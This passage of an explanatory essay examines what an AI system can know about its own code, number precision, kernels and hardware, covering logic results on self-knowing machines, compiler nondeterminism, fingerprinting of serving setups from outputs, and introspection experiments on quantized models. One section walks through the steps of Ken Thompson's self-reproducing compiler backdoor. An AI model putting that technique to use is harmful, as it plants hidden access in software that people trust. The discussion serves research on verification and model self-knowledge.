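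Carlson's machine can even prove that there are truths it doesn't know. Let φ(x) be "program x does not list the number x", and let e be the program that lists the numbers for which the machine knows φ. If the machine knew φ(e), program e would list e, and φ(e) would be false. So the machine doesn't know φ(e), program e does not list e, and φ(e) is true. The machine can carry out this argument without finding out which number e is.

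Alexander (2013), in *A machine that knows its own code*, gives up knowledge of factivity instead and constructs a machine that satisfies Reinhardt's schema.

1. For each program q, write down a set of axioms Σ(q). It contains the axioms of arithmetic, the basic rules for K except factivity, and statements to the effect that program q lists exactly what I know. For every axiom φ, it also contains Kφ.
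2. A program can derive the consequences of any such set one after another. Let p be the program that takes the text of q and lists the consequences of Σ(q).
3. By the recursion theorem, some program q does this with its own text. It lists the consequences of Σ(q), including the statement that q lists exactly what the machine knows.
4. Let the machine know exactly those consequences. The statement about q is then true, and Alexander checks that the other axioms are true as well. Everything that follows from them is therefore true, so the machine is factive.

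We can see from outside that this machine is factive, but by Reinhardt's argument the machine can't know this. Löb's theorem, which explains why two FairBots cooperate, also implies that the machine knows Kφ → φ only if it already knows φ. The theorem applies because the machine can express its knowledge in arithmetic and knows the necessary rules for K. For example, the machine knows "if I know that 1 + 1 = 2, then 1 + 1 = 2" because it knows that 1 + 1 = 2, but it can't know "if I know that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" because it would then also know that 0 = 1.

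*A note on knowing machines* (Aldini, Fano and Graziani, 2015) gives a case in which a machine of this kind does know that its knowledge is reliable. Let φ(x) be "program x lists the number x". Reinhardt's schema supplies a program e that lists exactly the numbers x for which the machine knows φ(x), and the machine knows that e does this. For x = e, the machine therefore knows Kφ(e) ↔ φ(e). This includes Kφ(e) → φ(e), which is factivity for the sentence φ(e).

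In *Do the Self-knowing Machines Dream of Knowing their Factivity?*, Aldini and colleagues call this a limited form of knowledge of factivity, but they also summarize it as "If I know which universal TM I am, then I know my factivity" (a universal TM is a program that can run any other). The summary is too strong because the case covers only one sentence. Löb's theorem also implies that Alexander's machine already knows this sentence, just as it knows that 1 + 1 = 2.

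A machine can know much more about other machines than about itself. Alexander describes a series of machines in which each knows the exact code of all the others and knows that those below it are factive, meaning that everything they know is true. This works provided that the order has no infinite descending sequence. A checker above an agent in the order could therefore know both the agent's code and that the agent is factive, although the agent can't know both about itself.

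### What this leaves open about levels

Alexander identifies a machine with the set of sentences it knows, and Koellner says that his discussion concerns only outputs, "extension, not intension". A programmer can keep adding useless instructions to program q indefinitely, and every version will list the same sentences. Alexander's machine can prove this, so it knows that each version lists exactly the sentences the machine knows. It "knows its own code" in the sense that it can name a program with the right outputs, though it doesn't know which of those programs is running.

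The theorems also don't distinguish between correctly compiled versions of a program, since these all list the same sentences. They make even fewer distinctions than the input-output function of an ordinary program, because it doesn't matter in what order or how fast the sentences are listed. An agent therefore couldn't use the theorems to find out which kernel it was running on.

The theorems don't apply directly to a language model either. A knowing machine knows every logical truth, and Koellner points out that most of these have more symbols than the observable universe has particles. Language models miss many consequences of what they state, and some of what they state is false. The theorems also restrict only what a machine can prove. Gödel allowed that people, after checking enough cases, might know with "empirical certainty" that a rule produces only truths. A system could likewise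 have good evidence about its code and its reliability without a proof of either.

### Compilers that the source code can't tell apart

A system's perfect proof of what its source code does would still not determine everything the machine does, because the definition of a programming language leaves some behaviour to the compiler. In C, for example, the compiler chooses which function runs first in the sum f() + g(). If f prints "A" and g prints "B", the program may print "AB" when built with one correct compiler and "BA" with another.

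Suppose that a program relies only on behaviour the language guarantees, so that the language determines its output for every input. The program can't print "compiler 1" under one correct compiler and "compiler 2" under another, because a compiler that changed the output would be incorrect. Searching for proofs doesn't help, because the search is part of the program and reaches the same conclusions under both compilers. To tell the compilers apart, the program has to use something the language leaves open, such as the order of the two functions or the time a calculation takes.

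A programming language can leave a neural network's output unspecified. In the four-input unit with every input on, one order of addition leads to "press" and another doesn't. If the language lets the compiler choose the order, the unit's source code and weights are compatible with both outputs, and a system that reads its own code and weights can prove only that it will produce one or the other.

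All of this assumes that the compiler is correct. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained how a compiler could insert malicious code into a program whose source code is flawless. His attack exploits the fact that programmers often write a compiler in the language it compiles, so an existing compiler has to translate each new version.

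1. The attacker changes the compiler's source code so that, whenever it compiles the program that checks users' passwords, it adds a secret password of the attacker's choosing.
2. The attacker makes a second change. Whenever the compiler compiles a compiler, it inserts both changes into the result.
3. The attacker compiles this source code once, installs the resulting binary (the file of machine instructions that actually runs), and restores the original source code.

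From then on, the source code of both the compiler and the password program is clean. But if someone recompiles the compiler from its clean source, the installed binary puts both changes back. The second change has to reproduce itself, and Thompson begins the lecture with a program that prints its own text. If the password program used Kleene's construction to print its source code, it would print the clean version, with no sign of the secret password. An outsider could find the change by examining the binary, but only with tools that the doctored compiler hasn't corrupted.

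Few systems are likely to face this attack, but a binary can also fail to match its source code by accident, as happened in 2025 when a TPU compiler fault affected Claude.

Alexander's machine has the same weakness. Suppose a faulty compiler makes its binary list one extra sentence, "0 = 1". The binary still lists the statement that program q lists exactly what the machine knows, but the statement is now false, because q doesn't list "0 = 1". The correct and faulty machines both list this statement about their code, though it is true only for the correct one. To rule out the fault, the machine would have to know that it is factive, and Alexander's construction gives up that knowledge.

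### Logical, empirical or a question of location

A system that is unsure which code it is running may be missing the result of a calculation, an observation, or knowledge of which machine it is. The online discussion *Three questions about source code uncertainty* starts from decision theory's usual assumption that programs know their source code. Its participants disagree about what kind of uncertainty people have about theirs.

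One view is that people's uncertainty about their own source code is *empirical*. They could learn the code in principle, but nobody has a scanner that can observe enough neurons. A reply to this view is that even a person with a complete brain scan would not know everything that follows from it. That person would still have *logical* uncertainty, like someone who knows the definition of pi but can't calculate its millionth digit.

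A third participant thinks part of the uncertainty is *indexical*, meaning that it concerns one's location. Even someone who could work out exactly which programs fit their behaviour so far would find several, which differ only in situations that haven't come up yet. Copies of that person in different possible worlds could have had the same experiences while running different programs from this list. The participant adds that a limit on program size would leave finitely many candidates, so a person could in principle narrow them down to one, unless they were in a simulation and wrong about the limit. But behaviour alone could narrow them down only to a group of programs that always act alike, since adding a useless instruction to a program doesn't change how it behaves.

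Applied to the two machines with buttons, the three kinds of uncertainty call for different remedies.

| What the system doesn't know | Kind | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Whether given weights and a given order of addition lead to "press" | logical | calculation |
| Which kernel the engineer installed on a server | empirical | a reliable record or a measurement |
| Which of two fully described machines it is | location | evidence that differs between the rooms |

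A perfect reasoner with a complete description of both rooms could still be unsure whether it was running on the shipped numbers or the rounded ones. Its uncertainty about its code would then be only uncertainty about which room it was in. This is a counterexample to a commenter's objection that uncertainty about one's code doesn't feel indexical, which assumes that a perfect reasoner can be unsure of its location but not of its code.

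Another participant proposes a separate category, "introspective" uncertainty, and predicting one's own reasoning may raise a special problem. The probability that A and B are both true can be calculated as the probability of A times the probability of B given A, or as the probability of B times the probability of A given B. In an example from the discussion, A is the statement "I am using the first of these formulas". Using the first formula makes A true and using the second makes it false, so the two calculations can give different answers, although ordinary probability theory assumes they are always equal.

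Several participants doubt that a brain has source code, and one asks whether neuron growth or the release of serotonin would be part of it. The same question applies to rounding in software, and the answer can change what kind of uncertainty a system has. Suppose the system knows everything about both rooms except which one it is in. If its code is the network give or take some rounding, it knows its code and is uncertain only about its location. If its code is the exact numbers, it doesn't know its code either. Under both definitions, more calculation can't tell it which room it is in, because two machines that carry out the same proof search correctly reach the same conclusions, and "I am in the shipped machine's room" can't be true in both rooms.

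## What a deployed system can find out about its own precision, kernels and hardware

If a system can't work out its precision, kernels and hardware by calculation, it needs evidence that differs between the possible setups. This evidence could come from four sources. Developers can describe the hardware and number format to the system, in training or in its instructions. A system with tools can read files. Someone, possibly the system itself, can run statistical tests on its outputs. Finally, the system might be able to introspect, which here means giving a report that is caused by the internal states it describes.

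In the button problem, a causal agent that counts only the shipped numbers as its own needs odds of better than 50 to 1 in favor of "shipped" before it presses. If it starts with even odds and uses a test that is right with probability a in either room, a result of "shipped" gives odds of a to 1 − a. The test therefore has to be right more than 50/51 of the time, or about 98%. A test that returns "shipped" in both rooms leaves the odds even.

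| Source | Descriptions it can reach | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' statements | Any that someone wrote down | A copy keeps the statement after the facts have changed |
| Files and hashes | Source code, stored weights, installed kernels | The running process may differ from the files or be on another computer |
| Tests on outputs | Any that measurably change the outputs | A new batch size or temperature can look like a new chip |
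| Introspection | Any that change the internal states and, through them, the report | The report may reflect the prompt or the training text instead |

### What developers tell the system

A language model learns facts about itself from its training text, as it learns other facts, and stores them in its weights. Quantization rarely changes an answer that a model gives with high confidence, so a model that has learned to say "I run in 16-bit precision" will probably still say so after an engineer rounds its weights to 4 bits. A model may also learn to give another company's model's name as its own if its training text contains many conversations with that model.

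Instructions that the serving program writes for each request can do better, because they can differ between machines. Waites (2026), in *The Agent That Doesn't Know Itself*, gives an example about memory rather than precision. His program replaces an agent's conversation with a summary when the conversation grows too long, a step called compaction. After a test in which one message was enough to trigger compaction, he asked the agent whether it had experienced any, and it said no. It described the summary accurately but said it was a briefing the system had supplied at the start. Waites then added a line to the agent's input giving the number of compactions so far, and the same model answered correctly.

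This is a single anecdote, but a serving program could supply the number format, kernel and batch size in the same way. The agent's answer would then be only as accurate as the line it read. If an engineer copied the shipped server's configuration to the quantized server without editing it, the quantized system would read that it was the original.

### Files and hashes

A *hash* is a short string that a program computes from a file's contents, and changing even one bit of the file almost always changes the hash. If a developer publishes the hash of the shipped weights, an agent with a command line can hash the weights file it finds and compare the two. A match is strong evidence that the file contains the shipped weights, but it doesn't show which kernels, batch size or chip are in use, because the same file can run with many combinations of them.

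A matching hash doesn't prove that the machine is calculating with the shipped weights, because a server can round the weights as it loads them and leave the file unchanged. The simplest of the three quantization methods used in *Anosognosia in LLMs* (Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata, 2026) just rounds each weight to the nearest available value, without needing any sample text. A mismatch doesn't prove that the weights are different either, since splitting a large file in two changes the hashes but leaves every weight the same.

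To identify the kernels, the agent would also have to hash the compiled routines and read a log of which ones the serving program selected. The batch size can change at every step, so the agent would need a continuous record of it.

All of this assumes that the agent is inspecting the computer that runs the model. An agent's commands may run in a container on one machine while the model runs on a graphics server elsewhere. A command that lists graphics chips would then list those of the container's machine, if it has any. In the button problem, the agent could read genuine files from the other room.

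### Identifying chips and software from outputs

Number formats and kernels slightly change a model's outputs, so a tester can use those outputs to infer what machine produced them. *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (Zhang, Foerster and colleagues, ICML 2025) demonstrates this for language models.

1. Run a model on every configuration that the unknown server might be using.
2. Ask it for random words, which keeps the scores of the leading tokens close together.
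3. Record the logarithms of those tokens' probabilities, and split each number into its sign, exponent and fraction.
4. Train a classifier to recognise each configuration from these patterns, then apply it to the unknown server's answers.

In the "white-box" setting, the tester knows which model the server runs and can run a copy of it. When only one factor varied at a time, the classifier always told an A100 from another NVIDIA chip, FP16 from BF16, and a plain attention kernel from a faster one. A harder test mixed chips, formats and attention kernels in 18 combinations. With 256 requests, the classifier was right 83.9% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. It identified the nine BF16 combinations every time but the nine FP16 ones only 64% to 74% of the time, probably because BF16 keeps fewer digits, so a different order of addition changes the result more.

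Number formats alone were easier to identify. For each of three models, the classifier distinguished FP16, BF16, an 8-bit version and a 4-bit version with over 99.5% accuracy. If its errors were spread evenly, this test would be good enough for the button problem.

In the "black-box" setting, the tester can't run the model and has to train the classifier on other models. Accuracy on four number formats ranged from 22.7% to 60.3%, compared with 25% for guessing. Even in the best case, the classifier recognised 98% of the 8-bit samples but only 9% of the 4-bit ones. The tester received the output probabilities in both settings, so the weaker results came from the lack of a reference copy.

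Some machines compute the same results, so a tester can't tell them apart by their outputs, however many the tester collects. Zhang and colleagues place such configurations in one "equivalence class". In tests on image classifiers, two NVIDIA chips with similar specifications, the RTX 8000 and the RTX 2080 Ti, fell into the same class. By contrast, changing the batch size changes the probabilities even on the same chip, so a tester needs separate reference data for each common batch size.

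In *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026) described a later method that uses only the text a chat user would see, without the probabilities. They built 30 systems from four serving programs, six attention backends (sets of kernels for the attention operation) and three types of chip. Their prompts asked for a yes or no, a rare string, a number hidden in a long text, or a sentence repeated 100 times. Questions on which a model is nearly undecided are especially useful. For example, when asked whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup, one model gave "yes" a probability of 38% on one system, 50% on another and 56% on a third.

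The table shows accuracy averaged over three small models. *Temperature* is the setting that controls how often a system picks a less probable token, and a temperature of zero means greedy decoding.

| Component | Guessing | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving program | 25% | 100% | 76% |
| Attention backend | 17% | 100% | 46% |
| Type of chip | 33% | 100% | 58% |

At temperature zero, 113 prompts were enough for some models. But Wimbauer and colleagues point out that the classifier then only has to match the answers to a system it has already seen. When they trained it on some batch sizes and tested it on a new one, accuracy fell to between 68% and 99%, depending on the model and component. With the wrong temperature, accuracy was between 30% and 49%. The tester also has to build the candidate systems in advance, which an outsider can't do if a company's serving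 software is secret.

### Whether an interface serves the stated model

Customers have a related problem, because a provider may advertise one model and serve a cheaper or quantized one. Identifying the model's family is comparatively easy, and Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work that did so with 95% accuracy in eight interactions. Precision is much harder to detect from text alone. Izawa and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Cai and others, in which text classifiers were close to chance at telling a quantized model's outputs from the original's. Izawa and colleagues got a similar result with a more sensitive method, in which they fed answers from 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions into the 16-bit model and trained a classifier on its internal states. The classifier identified the right version just under 40% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

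A tester with a trusted copy of the model can ask the copy and the interface the same questions and count the differences. At the rates Blagojevich and Sunderland measured for Clef-flash, 1,000 questions would produce about 58 differences from a 4-bit version, about 9 from the mildest 8-bit version and at most about 8 from a restart. The tester could therefore distinguish the 4-bit version from a restart, but not the mildest 8-bit version. A single changed answer proves very little, because at the highest restart rate a sample of 100 questions has a 57% chance of containing at least one.

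If the interface picks tokens at random, even the right model will give different answers to the same question. The tester then has to collect many answers from both the interface and the trusted copy, and check whether the two sets differ more than two sets from the trusted copy would. If an interface returns probabilities, monitoring them over time can reveal unannounced updates to the model or its infrastructure, according to work by Chauvin and others that Wimbauer and colleagues cite. But a new kernel and a slightly retrained model can both shift the probabilities, so detecting a shift doesn't identify its cause. The tester also has to decide how large a shift to allow, and that decision determines which machines count as serving "the same model".

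### Why a tester's access is not the model's own

A model in the middle of a conversation can't choose its prompts, repeat them as often as necessary and compare its answers with those from known machines, as an outside tester can. It receives the tokens that the serving program picked, but usually not their probabilities, and it has no record of what it would have answered on another chip. To use the World Cup question, it would have to detect that its 50% for "yes" would have been 38% on another machine. But the model computes with internal states that the tester never sees, and these could contain much clearer evidence.

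An agent with tools could test itself from outside by sending prompts to its own interface and renting chips for comparison. But a large provider spreads requests over many servers, so the answers might come from a different machine than the one the agent is running on. An agent running on the quantized machine could end up testing the shipped machine and conclude that it was running on the original.

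Introspection has the same limit as proof, because an introspective report is also an output. Two machines that always give the same outputs will give the same answer when asked which chip they run on, even if their chips differ. Introspection might therefore detect rounding or a change of kernel, but not a different arrangement of gates that produces identical results.

Temperature is difficult for a model to report for another reason. The serving program applies it after the network has calculated its scores, so the network's states contain no trace of it except through the words already chosen, which anyone reading the text can also see. This fits Izawa and colleagues' summary of a 2025 result by Song and others, in which models' reports of their own temperature depended on the wording of the prompt, and models were no better at predicting their own temperature than another model's.

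### Experiments on introspection

The best-known positive result is from 2025, when Jack Lindsey at Anthropic tested whether Claude models could detect changes to their *activations*, the numbers that pass from layer to layer. In some trials he added a pattern that represents a concept, and in others he changed nothing. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) describes the models' accuracy as "nontrivial". The change did not appear in the prompt, so the models must have used internal evidence.

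Singh and colleagues accept that the test requires internal evidence, but they question what the models detected. In each of Lindsey's trials, "someone altered my activations" and "my state is unusual" were either both true or both false, so accuracy alone can't show which one the models detected.

To separate them, Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt pushed a model towards a concept but nobody changed its activations. Four open-weight models often reported these trials as tampering, even when their instructions explained the difference. The experiment did not include the Claude model that Lindsey tested, which is not accessible outside Anthropic, so the findings may not apply to it. Lederman and Mahowald raised a related doubt in 2026, arguing that models notice something is wrong but can't identify the concept.

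Other apparent successes may not need internal evidence. In an experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and others, a model reads a false claim, such as that the capital of France is Rome. It must then predict a label that researchers derived from its internal states to measure how strongly those states favour the true or the false answer. Llama-3-70B was right 46% of the time for the true answer and 54% for the false one. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the input representations of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", and it scored 50% and 55%, so the model's success is no evidence that it examined its internal states.

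They set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The report must depend on internal states in a way that the input alone can't explain, and the model must represent those states as its own. A system doesn't need to meet the second condition to locate itself. Their example is a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed some size. This rule wouldn't count as self-monitoring, but it could still be a useful detector. False alarms matter more than whether the system meets the second condition, because a system that mistakes an odd prompt for a change in its machinery is unlikely to reach the 98% that the button problem requires.

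*Me, Myself, and π* (2026), by contrast, reports that frontier models have privileged access to their own policies, meaning how they would respond, and that this ability arises in ordinary training. Performance varies across models and tasks. In the button problem, this ability would help an agent predict whether it, and a copy that mostly agrees with it, will press. But a policy is an input-output function, and an agent can know it without knowing which numbers and kernels produce the outputs.

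### Asking a model for its own precision

At least two groups have asked models about their own quantization. *Building Self-Awareness of LLMs Over Weight Quantization* (Poon and Xu, 2025) reports that many models detect it accurately, especially when the prompt includes reference examples. Izawa and colleagues object that the examples revealed the labels and that the study had no baseline for guessing.

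Their own experiment used four models with 8 to 32 billion weights, each in 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions. They asked each model whether it had been modified, whether it was quantized, and how many bits its weights had. Each question came in 240 versions, with the answer options in different orders. The 8-bit models answered much like the 16-bit ones. Some 4-bit models said more often that they were quantized, but others didn't, and the results varied widely with the quantization method. Showing the models text they had written themselves did not consistently improve their answers.

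The models' activations nevertheless contained information about their precision that the models did not use in their answers. When all three versions processed the same prompt, a simple classifier could tell them apart almost perfectly from their activations after the first quantized layer. Its accuracy fell in the last third of the layers but stayed above 80%.

Izawa and colleagues then trained one adapter to work with all three versions of a model. The versions received identical text, so only their internal states could reveal the right answer. After training, the models named their bit-width correctly every time, even when asked in wordings not used in training. But the adapter had learned to recognise only one method of quantization. When an unfamiliar method produced the 8-bit version, the model always answered "16-bit", and even a change in how many weights shared a scale factor sharply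 reduced accuracy.

In the button problem, such an adapter would be reliable only if the engineer had used the quantization method the adapter was trained on. With an unfamiliar 8-bit method, the system in the quantized machine's room would report 16 bits. A causal agent that trusted the report would press in both rooms, for a total of −49. The adapter also adds weights that the developer didn't ship, so under a description that lists the exact numbers, the system with the adapter is no longer the original system.

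These results cover models with at most 32 billion weights and no step-by-step reasoning, so larger models might do better. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) proposes asking, after a change to a model's computation, whether anything changed, how sure the model is, where the change occurred, what kind of change it was, and what was lost. The questions about precision cover only whether something changed and what kind of change it was.

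No one appears to have published an experiment in which a model was asked which kernel it was running on. The platform tests show that kernels detectably affect a model's output probabilities, at least when a tester has a reference copy. Whether a model could learn to report its kernel is unknown, and an adapter trained on a few kernels might fail on a new one, as the precision adapter did on new quantization methods.
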